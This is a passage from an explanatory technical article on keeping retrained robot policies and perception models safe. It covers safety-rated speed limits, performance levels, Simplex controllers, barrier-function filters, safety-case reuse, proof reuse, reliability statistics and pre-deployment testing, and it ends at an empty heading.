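The zones are large enough only if the arm stays within a certain speed. In the earlier example, the arm needs 0.15 metres to brake from 1.0 m/s. If a retrained policy moved it at 1.5 m/s, the same brakes would need 0.34 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Motor drives with a safety-rated speed limit prevent this by stopping the arm if its measured speed exceeds that limit. Similar limits can cap the arm's force or confine it to part of its workspace, whichever model produces the commands.

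An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, classes it as a complementary measure for cases where other safeguards have failed or been defeated. A team therefore can't use an emergency stop to make up for a missing scanner.

### What a performance level means

The standard ISO 13849-1 rates safety functions at five performance levels, from a to e. Designers choose the required level by asking how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could still get out of the way. They must then show that the whole function, from the sensor to the brakes, rarely has a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves it unable to work when needed. The table gives the dangerous failure rates that IFA lists, with their equivalents in years of continuous operation.

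| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These figures apply to a single machine. A fleet of 500 arms running around the clock operates for a total of 4.4 million hours a year, so even at level d it could have up to four dangerous failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because a person would also have to be in the way.

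To qualify for a level, a system needs both a low failure rate and measures against design and software faults. Most redundant or self-testing systems also need measures against a single cause disabling several parts at once. IFA describes a points system for scoring measures against these shared causes, with a pass mark of 65 out of 100.

The calculation suits relays and switches because they break at rates that manufacturers can measure. A neural network doesn't wear out, and if it misses a worker in a certain posture, a backup copy will miss the same worker. A self-test can detect a stuck relay but not a missed person, because it has no correct answer to compare the network's output with. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so there is no set procedure to follow.

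Testing alone can hardly show that a perception model is safe enough. A model that loses track of a person once in 1,000 hours fails at ten times the upper limit for level a. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets the limit for level d, a team would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Five hundred robots running around the clock would take about eight months to accumulate those hours, and the evidence would apply only to the set of parameters tested.

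### Handing control to a simpler controller

Engineers can avoid certifying the network by putting a simpler program in charge of it. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), one such design, Simplex, was originally meant for testing new controllers and updating control software on running systems. It combines a capable but unproven controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller to use. The retrained model serves as the unproven controller.

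In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the monitor hands control to the safe controller if the next action could, within one time step, put the machine in a state where that controller can no longer guarantee safety. Suppose a mobile robot approaches a stationary pallet at 1.0 m/s. It brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 metres to stop, and the monitor checks its commands every tenth of a second.

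1. At 0.40 metres from the pallet, another step at this speed would leave 0.30 metres. The robot could still stop, so the model keeps control.
2. At 0.30 metres, another step would leave only 0.20 metres. The monitor therefore switches to the safe controller.
3. The safe controller brakes, and the robot stops 5 cm before the pallet.

The monitor uses the robot's speed, its distance from the pallet and the next command, so the check stays the same when the model changes. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies this to a policy that keeps learning on the real machine, and its safety guarantee holds whether or not the learning succeeds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a rule that returns control to the capable controller once the system is safe and stable.

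Similar designs exist for heavy machinery. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025) describes a monitor that activates a conventional controller when a neural network behaves unsafely. The monitor draws on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety.

The guarantee covers only the situations for which engineers have verified the safe controller. Braking is enough to avoid a pallet, but not a forklift driving towards the robot.

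### Changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a quantity b that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. A filter limits how fast b may fall:

rate of change of b ≥ −γ · b

The constant γ sets how early the robot slows down. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them, b = d − 0.5, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

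speed ≤ γ · (d − 0.5)

The filter selects the permitted speed closest to the one the model asked for. With γ = 1 per second and a model that always asks for 1.0 m/s, the result is:

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

This robot never has to brake harder than 1 m/s². With γ = 4, it could keep its full speed until it was 0.75 metres from the person, but would then have to brake at 4 m/s², twice what the robot in the pallet example can manage. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away under the original filter when they are 2 metres apart. *Physical AI* therefore requires corrective actions that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the filter finds no solution.

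The filter also needs an accurate distance. If a perception model reports every person 0.2 metres too far away, the robot stops at 0.3 metres instead of 0.5, even though the filter works as designed. The designer can subtract the largest expected error from d, but retraining may increase that error. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) explains that this kind of correction works when the errors stay within a fixed bound, whereas a learned model's error is an unknown function of the robot's true state.

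Missing an object is even worse, because an undetected object places no limit on the robot's speed. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that ordinary barrier filters assume the robot perceives all of its surroundings.

### A shield around a safety-trained policy

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm has to complete tasks safely, for instance without hitting clutter or a person's hand. It also provided 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for training. Training on such demonstrations reduces unsafe contact but leaves a great deal of it. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the VLA π0.5 in 900 attempts, half involving clutter and half involving hands holding objects. The model violated a safety constraint in 71.1% of attempts before it was fine-tuned on the *LIBERO-Safety* demonstrations,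 and in 52.6% afterwards.

Wang and colleagues then placed a geometric shield between the policy and the motor controller. The shield builds a three-dimensional map from a depth camera and identifies the object to pick up and its destination. The arm may touch these two, but almost everything else counts as an obstacle. The shield predicts where the gripper and any carried object will be over the next five actions, which take a quarter of a second. If an action would bring either of them within 6.67 cm of an obstacle, the shield releases only the actions before it. If that action is the first of the five, the gripper retreats briefly and the shield checks again.

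The table compares four policies on their own, with VLSA (an earlier barrier-function filter), and with the new shield.

| Policy | Violations alone | Violations with VLSA | Violations with shield | Success without violation, alone → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 after safety fine-tuning | 52.6% | 37.7% | 6.1% | 25.3% → 25.6% |
| Original π0.5 | 71.1% | 49.8% | 22.7% | 6.7% → 14.6% |
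| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 6.9% → 14.8% |
| VLAct | 69.3% | 44.8% | 26.1% | 4.3% → 13.9% |

The shield mostly turned the fine-tuned policy's violations into harmless failures. About 68% of attempts with the shield ended with neither a violation nor a success, compared with 22% without it. Depending on the policy, 6% to 26% of attempts were still unsafe with the shield, so good results before a model is retrained don't guarantee good results afterward.

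On average, the filter took 21 milliseconds to compute, the policy 48 and perception 171. In 171 milliseconds, a hand moving at 2 m/s, the reaching speed in the ISO 13855 standard, travels 34 cm, five times the distance at which the shield intervenes. In the simulated scenes with moving hands, the fine-tuned policy had violations in 4.7% of attempts both with and without the shield.

In tests on a real arm with an obstacle in its path, the shield raised contact-free completions from 0 to 20 out of 20. But it relies on neural networks to recognise what the arm may touch. If they misclassified a hand as part of the target object, the shield would allow contact with the hand. It is useful as an extra layer of protection but does not replace a safety-rated stop.

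### Correcting the perception model's output

In the cruise-control simulations mentioned earlier, Miao and colleagues corrected the perception models' estimates before passing them to the controller. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 when the controller received exact positions from the simulator, but only in the nine clear-weather scenarios when it received the models' uncorrected estimates.

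The correction uses a second network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of perception estimates and true states. For each new estimate, this network produces a set of states the car might be in, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the perception model estimates a gap of 20 metres to the car ahead but the set includes gaps as short as 14 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 14 metres. The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe, and the car took on average 2.8% longer to complete them than with perfect perception.

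In the remaining 12 scenarios, the set sometimes excluded the car's true state, so the controller did not account for it. The safety proof requires the set to contain the true state every time, but on test data it did so in only 91.2% of cases. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller and another controller had none, so the effect of a perception error also depended on which controller was used.

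The second network learned the errors of one particular perception model. A team that retrains that model also has to recalibrate the correction.

### Failures with a shared cause

A safeguard that relies on the retrained model's output can fail when the model does. For example, the distance filter fails when the model misses a person.

A backup detector helps only to the extent that it misses different people from the first detector. Suppose each detector misses one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If half of the first detector's misses have a cause that also makes the second fail, such as poor light, both miss the same person once in 2,000 cases.

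This reasoning affected the choice of detectors in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025). The paper advises against using a particular neural network to detect pedestrians in lidar data because it resembles the network that processes the robot's stereo camera images, and another lidar method was available. The detectors send their outputs to a safety controller rated at level e, which can compare them and stop the robot if, for example, one channel detects a person within 4 metres but another finds no high-visibility vest.

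Sensors that work on different physical principles can help when one of them fails. On Amazon's older drone, two landing switches could reportedly outvote a faulty lidar. But different sensors can still fail from a shared cause. *Physical AI* warns that power-supply faults can affect components that are otherwise isolated.

### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power makes many machines harmless, but it can drop a raised load or release a carton from a suction gripper. IFA therefore calls for additional protection where outside forces such as gravity can move a machine, for instance an extra mechanical brake on a vertical axis. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to specify what the machine does when it loses energy. A drone falls if its propellers stop, so its safe response may be a controlled landing.

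A two-legged robot needs a working controller even to stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, researchers at Siemens put a humanoid in a work cell with a light curtain, a safety-rated controller and a wireless safety link. Established methods can rate this equipment up to the point where it sends the stop command. The robot's balancing policy then has to bring it to a stable stand, and no one has established a failure rate for that step.

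The researchers interrupted communication 12 times, and the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds each time. That is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five. Retraining the balancing policy would change the part that carries out the stop, even if the light curtain and its controller stayed the same.

### When people loosen the limits

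Suppose the warehouse arm's retrained policy swings closer to the aisle and triggers 30 protective stops an hour instead of three. If each takes 20 seconds to clear, the arm loses ten minutes an hour instead of one. Shrinking the scanner's zone is the easiest way to restore output, but it removes the protection just when the arm is moving closer to people.

The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise people's motivation to defeat safety functions. This motivation also arises when a robot asks for human help instead of stopping. Sinha and colleagues warn that too many such requests can overwhelm operators.

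The remedy for the warehouse arm is to correct its path and leave the zone unchanged. If someone counts the protective stops, an unexplained rise is also an early sign that an update has changed how the robot moves.

### How much testing a safeguard can save

An independent safeguard can reduce the testing a retrained model needs for the hazards it covers. If the scanner covers every approach to the warehouse arm, the drives limit its speed, and the arm can stop safely in any position with any permitted load, then the team doesn't have to prove that the retrained model detects every person, because the stop works without the model. The team still has to check that the new version stays within the assumptions behind the stop. If the policy starts picking heavier cartons or reaching further into the aisle, the old braking distance or scanner zone may no longer be enough.

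Hazards outside the safeguard's coverage need as much testing as before. A scanner can't prevent the arm from dropping a carton on someone's foot or mixing dangerous cleaning agents. Sinha and colleagues similarly write that established control methods give strong assurances about physical limits such as distance, but often fall short when safety depends on what objects are and how people use them.

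If the stop depends on the retrained model's output, or if the model has to carry out the stop, the safeguard does not reduce the testing that function needs. The team has to test the model and the safeguard together, including the longest reaction time and the people the model is most likely to miss.

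## How much of the old safety evidence still counts?

The evidence that a working robot is safe usually forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The warehouse arm's safety case might include brake measurements, tests of the laser scanner and person detector, and the fleet's operating record. Repeating all of this work each time the team retrains the detector would be slow and expensive, but if the team repeats too little, it will be relying on evidence about a model the arm no longer runs.

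### Sorting the claims

A change impact analysis helps the team decide which safety evidence to produce again. The team lists every claim in the safety case and identifies whether its evidence depends on the model's weights, the data, the interface between the model and other software, or the hardware. It keeps a claim if the change can't affect the evidence, and rechecks it if the evidence probably still applies. If the evidence describes only the previous version, that evidence is void, and the team has to support the claim with new evidence even though the claim may still be true.

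Suppose the team fine-tunes the arm's person detector on 5,000 new images from a dimly lit aisle. Any of the weights may change, but the camera, computer and network structure stay the same. The planner uses the detections to slow the arm early, and a separate laser scanner stops the arm if someone comes too close.

| Claim | What the evidence depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner stops the arm before contact at up to 1.0 m/s | Hardware | Kept, if the speed limit and the heaviest load stay the same |
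| The original training images have correct labels | Data | Kept |
| The training images represent the places where the arm works | Data | Rechecked, along with the labels of the 5,000 new images |
| The planner can read the detector's output | Interface | Kept, if the format and units stay the same |
| The detector processes each image within 40 milliseconds | Hardware and weights | Rechecked in crowded scenes |
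| The detector finds 95% of crouching workers within 4 metres | Weights | Void |
| A decision threshold of 0.5 suits the planner | Weights and interface | Void |
| The tracker can bridge the gaps between detections | Weights | Void |
| The monitor recognises unfamiliar images | Weights and data | Void |

The processing time needs only a recheck because the network still performs the same calculations on each image, although it may output more candidate boxes for the software to sort. The old evidence for the tracker is void, even though the tracker's code has not changed, because that evidence depended on how the old detector's misses were spread over time.

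Such dependencies are easy to overlook. In Waymo's school-bus recall, an older feature made the cars drive on, and a list of claims about only the new predictions would have left that feature out. The team therefore has to trace the model's output to every piece of software that uses it.

### Transfer assurance

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned model. In its six stages, the team defines the model's role in the system's safety, sets requirements for the model, justifies the data, justifies how the model was trained, verifies the model against the requirements, and checks it within the complete system. Each stage produces documents that support the safety argument.

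In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) note that current practice would require repeating all six stages after retraining, because even a small change in the data can affect a model unpredictably. They propose a process that repeats only some of the work.

Before the robot enters service, the team goes through the finished safety case for assumptions that could stop being true and builds monitors for them. In one example, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 is acceptable because the system encounters the objects it classifies only about once in ten hours. If the accuracy figure applies to those encounters, the classifier makes about one error every 77 hours. If the encounters become hourly, the same model makes an error about every 7.7 hours. A monitor that counts the classifier's reports can detect the increase in encounters.

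When a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess the effect on the safety case and record their reasoning in a change impact report. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to automate this judgement. The team may restrict where the robot works instead of retraining the model. If the team does retrain it, they should choose a method that preserves as much of the evidence as possible, such as freezing some of the network's layers so that their weights can't change.

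The team then has to justify the new data and labels and update the monitors. Further work on the old data and the frozen layers "may be unnecessary". This is reasonable for the old labels, but freezing layers saves less work than it seems to. The frozen layers of the arm's detector would still compute the same features from an image, but the retrained layers could combine them differently and miss a crouching worker. The claim about crouching workers concerns the detector's final output, so the old evidence for it no longer counts, whether or not some layers were frozen.

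Some of the researchers behind AMLAS have used it to build a safety case for a satellite-based system that detects wildfires. Transfer assurance, however, was only a concept in 2023. Picardi and colleagues' paper on it contains no experiment, and they acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly re-assuring a model that learns incrementally. They also found no guidance on when to collect more data, when to relabel existing data and when to narrow the permitted use.

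### Reusing a mathematical proof

For small networks, a verifier can prove a statement about infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests can do. The statement has the form:

for every input x in D_in, the output f(x) is in D_out

D_in might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 2/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and D_out every output in which "person" has the highest score. One way to prove that every image in D_in produces an output in D_out is to calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. If the ranges at the last layer lie within D_out, the proof is complete.

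*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes when such a proof still holds after fine-tuning. The verifier checks each layer of the new network separately against the ranges from the old proof. If every layer turns all inputs within its old range into outputs within the next layer's old range, the old conclusion applies to the new network. If a layer fails, the verifier can widen the range that was exceeded and check whether the values return to the old ranges in a later layer. In the worst case, it has to verify the whole network again.

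An old proof often still holds after a small change because the ranges recorded in it are wider than necessary. In one example, the range of inputs was slightly enlarged. The old proof covered values of a neuron up to 12, and a quick calculation put the new maximum at 12.4. An exact calculation put it at only 6.2, because the two neurons that raise its value cannot both be at their maximum at the same time. The extra margin can also cover a small change in the weights.

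Cheng and Yan tested whether an earlier safety proof could be reused on a one-tenth-scale car that steered by camera. They fine-tuned its network in several small steps, and the proof still held in all four cases they measured. Checking this took 4% to 38% of the original verification time, counting only the slowest of the checks that could run in parallel. However, they froze the weights of the convolutional layers, which filter the image at the front of the network, and verified only the layers after them. They limited verification to those later layers largely because the available tools could not handle the whole network.

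*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the plan of a proof instead of its ranges. Its verifier splits a hard problem into cases according to whether particular neurons are active, and keeps splitting until it can solve each case. For an updated network, IVAN starts from the splits that helped before. It still has to prove every case with the new weights, so reusing the splits reduces the computation needed for new evidence but does not carry over any of the old results.

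When image classifiers were updated by rounding their weights to 16 or 8 bits, IVAN verified them 2.4 times as fast, on average, as starting from scratch. Ugare and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but they did test random changes to every weight. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as starting from scratch, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of the five networks. They argue that even the 2% changes alter a network more than fine-tuning usually does. If that holds for the fine-tuning a team actually carries out, IVAN may also be faster for retrained models.

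If only the last layer changes, a formula gives a size of change for which the old splits are certain to be enough:

permitted change ≤ proven margin / (‖C‖ · largest signal entering the last layer)

C is the list of weights that defines the property, and ‖C‖ is its length as a vector. Suppose the property concerns a single output, so that ‖C‖ = 1. If the proof shows that this output stays at least 2 above its limit, and that the input to the last layer never has a length above 10, the property will still hold after the last layer's weights change by up to 0.2, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This guarantee does not cover fine-tuning that alters earlier layers.

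Proof reuse does not always save time. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a related technique that reuses parts of a proof for many questions about the same network. A reusable part must be broad enough to cover many questions but narrow enough for the proof to succeed. These requirements conflict when different questions leave different neurons' activity uncertain, and in some cases the technique was very unlikely to save time. A tool that automatically decides whether and where to use it was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

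The networks in these studies are tiny for robotics. IVAN's test networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons. Those in the limits study by Das and colleagues had seven layers of 200 neurons, or fewer than a million parameters, while the robot policy π0.5 has 2.7 billion. The proofs about images also cover only small alterations to particular pictures. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a crouching worker, so a verifier can't prove that a detector finds them all.

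### Repairing a certificate locally

A barrier certificate is a proof about movement. It is a function B of the robot's state, such as its position and speed, that meets three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 wherever the robot may start
- B > 0 wherever the robot would be unsafe
- B(next state) ≤ λ · B(current state), with λ between 0 and 1, in every state that is not unsafe

A robot that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. (The sign is the reverse of the speed filter's, where b was positive while the robot was safe.) The third condition depends on the policy, since the policy determines the next state.

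In November 2026, Lv, Wang and colleagues published *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, which deals with obstacles that appear after a robot enters service. Their method draws a box around the new obstacle and leaves the policy and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the last layer of the certificate's neural network. If that fails, it adjusts the policy as well, and as a last resort it retrains both. A final check covers the states in which the robot enters or leaves the box.

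The tests used four small simulated control problems and added five obstacles to each, one after another. The table gives the times for the first three.

| Problem | First obstacle, full retraining | First obstacle, local repair | Second obstacle, local repair | Third obstacle, local repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s |
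| Pendulum | No result in 7,200 s | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s |

Full retraining produced no result for the second or third obstacle on any of the problems. Lv and colleagues report that local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average where full retraining succeeded, but the table shows only three such cases, with ratios from about 3 to 26. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the original ones.

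The method is designed for changes in the robot's surroundings, not in its policy's weights. If a team retrains the whole policy, the third condition could fail in any state, so the team has to check it everywhere. The old certificate would still cover most of the workspace if the robot used the new policy only inside a defined region and the previous one elsewhere. Even then, the method requires an equation for how the robot moves, which is unlikely to be available for a VLA that handles soft packaging by camera. Its last-layer repair may also not be flexible enough for more complex problems.

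### Why monitors need recalibrating

Some robots have a monitor that warns when an image is unlike the training data, so the software can slow the robot or ask for help. One common design checks the values of neurons inside the network. For their model car, Cheng and Yan recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one layer across the whole dataset, added a buffer, and treated any image that produced a value outside these limits as unfamiliar.

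Retraining the layers before that point changes what the values mean. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 3 on familiar images before retraining and ranges from 0 to 4 on the same images afterward, the old monitor will raise alarms about ordinary aisles. If the range shrinks to between 0 and 1 instead, the monitor will miss an unfamiliar image that produces a value of 2. The second error is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to complain when the monitor stays silent.

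The network versions that Cheng and Yan compared could share one set of limits because their convolution weights were frozen. Even so, new images can produce values outside the old limits. Widening the limits to include the 5,000 images from the dim aisle would stop the alarms there, but it would also make the monitor accept other images with similar values. The team must therefore show that the detector works across the wider range before widening the monitor's limits.

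Even a monitor that doesn't read anything inside the network may need adjustment after retraining. Picardi and colleagues suggest using a moisture sensor to judge when fog makes an image classifier unreliable. Retraining doesn't affect the sensor, but it may change how much fog the classifier can tolerate, and then the alarm level has to change too. If a monitor counts emergency stops, the team has to decide after an update whether a new rate indicates a fault or is normal for the updated robot.

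### Does a million safe hours carry over?

Suppose a fleet of arms has run the previous detector for a million hours without once failing to slow for a person. By the calculation used earlier for performance levels, this shows with 95% confidence that such failures occur at a rate below three per million hours. After retraining, the fleet's record is still evidence about the brakes, joints and scanners if those parts are unchanged. It also shows how often people cross an arm's path, and the stored images can be used to test the retrained detector. But the failure rate depended on the previous weights, so the limit of three per million hours does not apply to the retrained detector.

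In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a 2020 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, one contributor gave the strict rule that developers must repeat the testing after a software change unless a formal argument shows that the change can't affect reliability. Fine-tuning a person detector almost never meets that condition. The team may still have good reasons to think that the retrained version is better, which raises the question of whether the old record then counts for something.

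Littlewood, Salako and colleagues answer this question mathematically in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). They count failures per demand, or each time the system has to act, rather than per hour. If a person steps into a robot arm's path once every 200 operating hours, a million hours contain 5,000 demands. If the previous version handled all of them without a failure, we can be about 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.

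The calculation assumes that the new system does the same job in the same environment, and that the test demands are independent and representative of real use. The assessor also has to state a confidence c that the new system is no worse than the old one. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the new system the highest expected probability of failure. Without any new tests, and as long as c is greater than α, this is:

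worst expected failure probability = 1 − (c − α) · (1 − p)

Here p is the limit for the old system (0.001) and α is the remaining doubt about that limit (0.01). With c = 0.9, the result is 11%, which is so high because the method assumes that the new system fails on every demand in the cases the assessor has not ruled out.

The figure falls quickly as the retrained version handles new demands without failure. For comparison, the last column shows the result without the old record, assuming that every failure probability is equally likely before the first test. This simple assumption is not a worst case.

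| New demands without failure | Worst case, 90% confident it is no worse | Worst case, 99% confident it is no worse | Old record ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old record is most useful when there are few new tests. After 1,000 demands it makes hardly any difference, and the worst-case figure never falls below 0.1%, the limit for the old system. Littlewood and colleagues show that this minimum disappears if the assessor believes the old system may have been perfect and is confident enough in the replacement. Believing in possible perfection can be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but it is not defensible for a neural network that detects people.

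They also warn against using the old system's whole range of likely failure probabilities as the starting point for the new one, which can seem cautious when an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system is expected to fail once in 1,000 demands. After 100,000 new demands without failure, this method gives an expected failure probability of 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. This gap arises because an improvement may turn a very bad system into a moderately bad one. Testing would almost certainly expose a system that fails once in 1,000 demands, but one that fails once in 30,000 has about a 4% chance of passing all 100,000.

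Confidence that a retrained robot is no worse than the previous version needs separate evidence. Higher accuracy on a test set supports it only if the set has the same mix of people, postures and lighting as the situations the robot must respond to in service. Accuracy and failure probability are both averages, so either can hide worse performance around crouching workers.

The assumption that the environment hasn't changed is often the hardest to meet, because such a change is a common reason for retraining. If the team fine-tuned the detector for a dimly lit aisle, the 5,000 demands from the brighter aisles can at most support its use in those aisles, and the dim aisle needs new trials.

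## Which tests should the retrained robot pass before it returns to work?

Suppose a team has fine-tuned the warehouse arm's person detector for the dim aisle and its picking policy for a new type of carton. The team can produce the missing safety evidence without endangering anyone by starting with stored data and letting the arm work near people only after it has passed the other tests. The table lists eight steps, roughly in order of rising cost and risk.

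| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set, compared case by case | People whom the previous version detected and the retrained version misses | Situations absent from the set, and errors that build up as the robot moves |
| Replay of recorded incidents | The return of a known fault | Faults nobody has recorded |
| Closed-loop simulation | Errors that build on one another, including in scenes too dangerous to stage | Effects the simulator gets wrong, such as the grip on soft packaging |
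| Timing on the robot's own computer | Slower reactions and long pauses | Fast but wrong reactions |
| Measured stopping distances | Worn brakes, heavier loads and higher speeds | Stops that the model never requests |
| Supervised physical trials | Problems with real contact, light and wear | Rare failures |
| Shadow mode, with the previous version in control | Disagreements between the versions in daily work | The results of the retrained version's own movements |
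| Release to a few robots | Effects on co-workers, and faults that take weeks to appear | Failures too rare for a small group of robots |

If the arm fails a step and the team trains the model again, it has to repeat the earlier steps too.

The team should fix the pass criteria before it sees any results. Someone who has spent weeks on an update and finds that it misses 12 people in 1,000 will be tempted to decide that 15 is acceptable. For the warehouse arm, the criteria might be:

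- The retrained detector finds every crouching person in the test set whom the previous version found.
- The arm's longest reaction time is at most 0.10 seconds.
- The arm stops from 1.0 m/s within 0.15 metres while carrying its heaviest carton.
- The arm's success rate is at most 5 percentage points below the previous version's.

### Which errors matter to the planner?

Average accuracy gives the same weight to missing a person next to the arm as to missing one 30 metres away. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed scoring a car's object detector by how much its errors change the car's planned path.

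They trained a neural network to act as the planner. From a map and the objects around the car over the past two seconds, it estimates how likely the car is to be in each 30-centimetre square at several moments over the next four seconds. The planner runs once with the true objects, which people have labelled, and once with the detector's output. The score adds up the differences between the two predictions:

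score = Σ D_KL(P_t ‖ Q_t)

P_t is the prediction for moment t given the true objects, and Q_t is the prediction given the detected objects. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. For a simplified planner that either brakes or drives on, it is the sum of P · ln(P/Q) over these two choices. Suppose this planner brakes with 90% probability given the true objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead and this probability falls to 10%, the score is 1.76. If the detector misses a distant parked car and it falls only to 85%, the score is 0.01.

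Philion and colleagues generated scenes in which their new score and standard measures disagreed, and people sided with the new score 79% of the time. The study measured agreement with human judgement, so it does not show that a detector with a better score causes fewer collisions.

*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores depend on the planner, so a team should compare only scores from the same planner. The natural choice for the warehouse arm is its own planner. The team can give it both versions' detections for the same images and list every case in which the retrained version would make the arm move faster or closer to a person.

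### Why is training loss a poor guide?

Developers often judge a learned policy by its validation loss, which is its error on demonstrations kept out of training. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (robomimic, 2021) found that a policy's success rate could keep rising while its validation loss rose substantially. Adding more validation data did not help identify the best version. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports that the version with the lowest loss could do 50 to 100% worse than the best one.

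Cowling studied the problem on a low-cost arm that picks up a green ball, leaving two red ones, and drops it in a basket. Four kinds of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, made a total of 930 attempts on the real arm. To compare the policies, Cowling calculated each one's action error, the average difference between its commands and the demonstrator's in 25 held-out demonstrations.

More demonstrations lowered the action error and raised the success rate for every kind of policy. But among versions trained on the same number of demonstrations, those with lower error did not succeed more often. Across different kinds of policy, those with lower error mostly succeeded less often. Diffusion Policy, which generates movements by removing noise step by step, had the lowest error in the study when trained on the full recordings, yet it succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

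This reversal arose partly because Cowling measured the error over a longer stretch of movement for some policies than for others. Comparing π0.5 with SmolVLA, a small VLA, is fairer. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 5.11 for π0.5 and 4.98 for SmolVLA, but π0.5 succeeded in 73% of attempts and SmolVLA in only 38%. Most of this gap in success came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm from its resting position. When the arm did start moving, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

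A test set of demonstrations can't show a robot failing to move, because the demonstrators always eventually moved. Staying still can even improve a policy's score, since some recordings start before the demonstrator does. When Cowling removed these idle openings from Diffusion Policy's training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, a gain that nothing in the validation figures had indicated.

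A team that repeats a training run could face the same problem. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random element of training. The action errors differed by about 1%, but the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. Lighting also affected how often the arm started, which is relevant to the dim aisle. The test room was darker than the demonstrations, and the Diffusion Policy versions tested there started in 2 of 50 attempts. The same versions started in 16 of 50 under brighter light.

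For SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy, the loss was misleading even about the progress of training. These policies learn by removing noise that the software has added to demonstrations, and the loss measures how well they do this rather than how accurate the final movement is. The loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run after a tenth of its planned length.

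Cowling studied one task on one arm, mostly with ten attempts per version, so other robots may fail in other ways. Action error is still useful for deciding when to stop training and for detecting a broken run. Cowling also proposes giving the policy the opening images of a demonstration and calculating whether its commands would move the arm within a second. This check is quick but still needs testing.

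### Replaying recorded incidents

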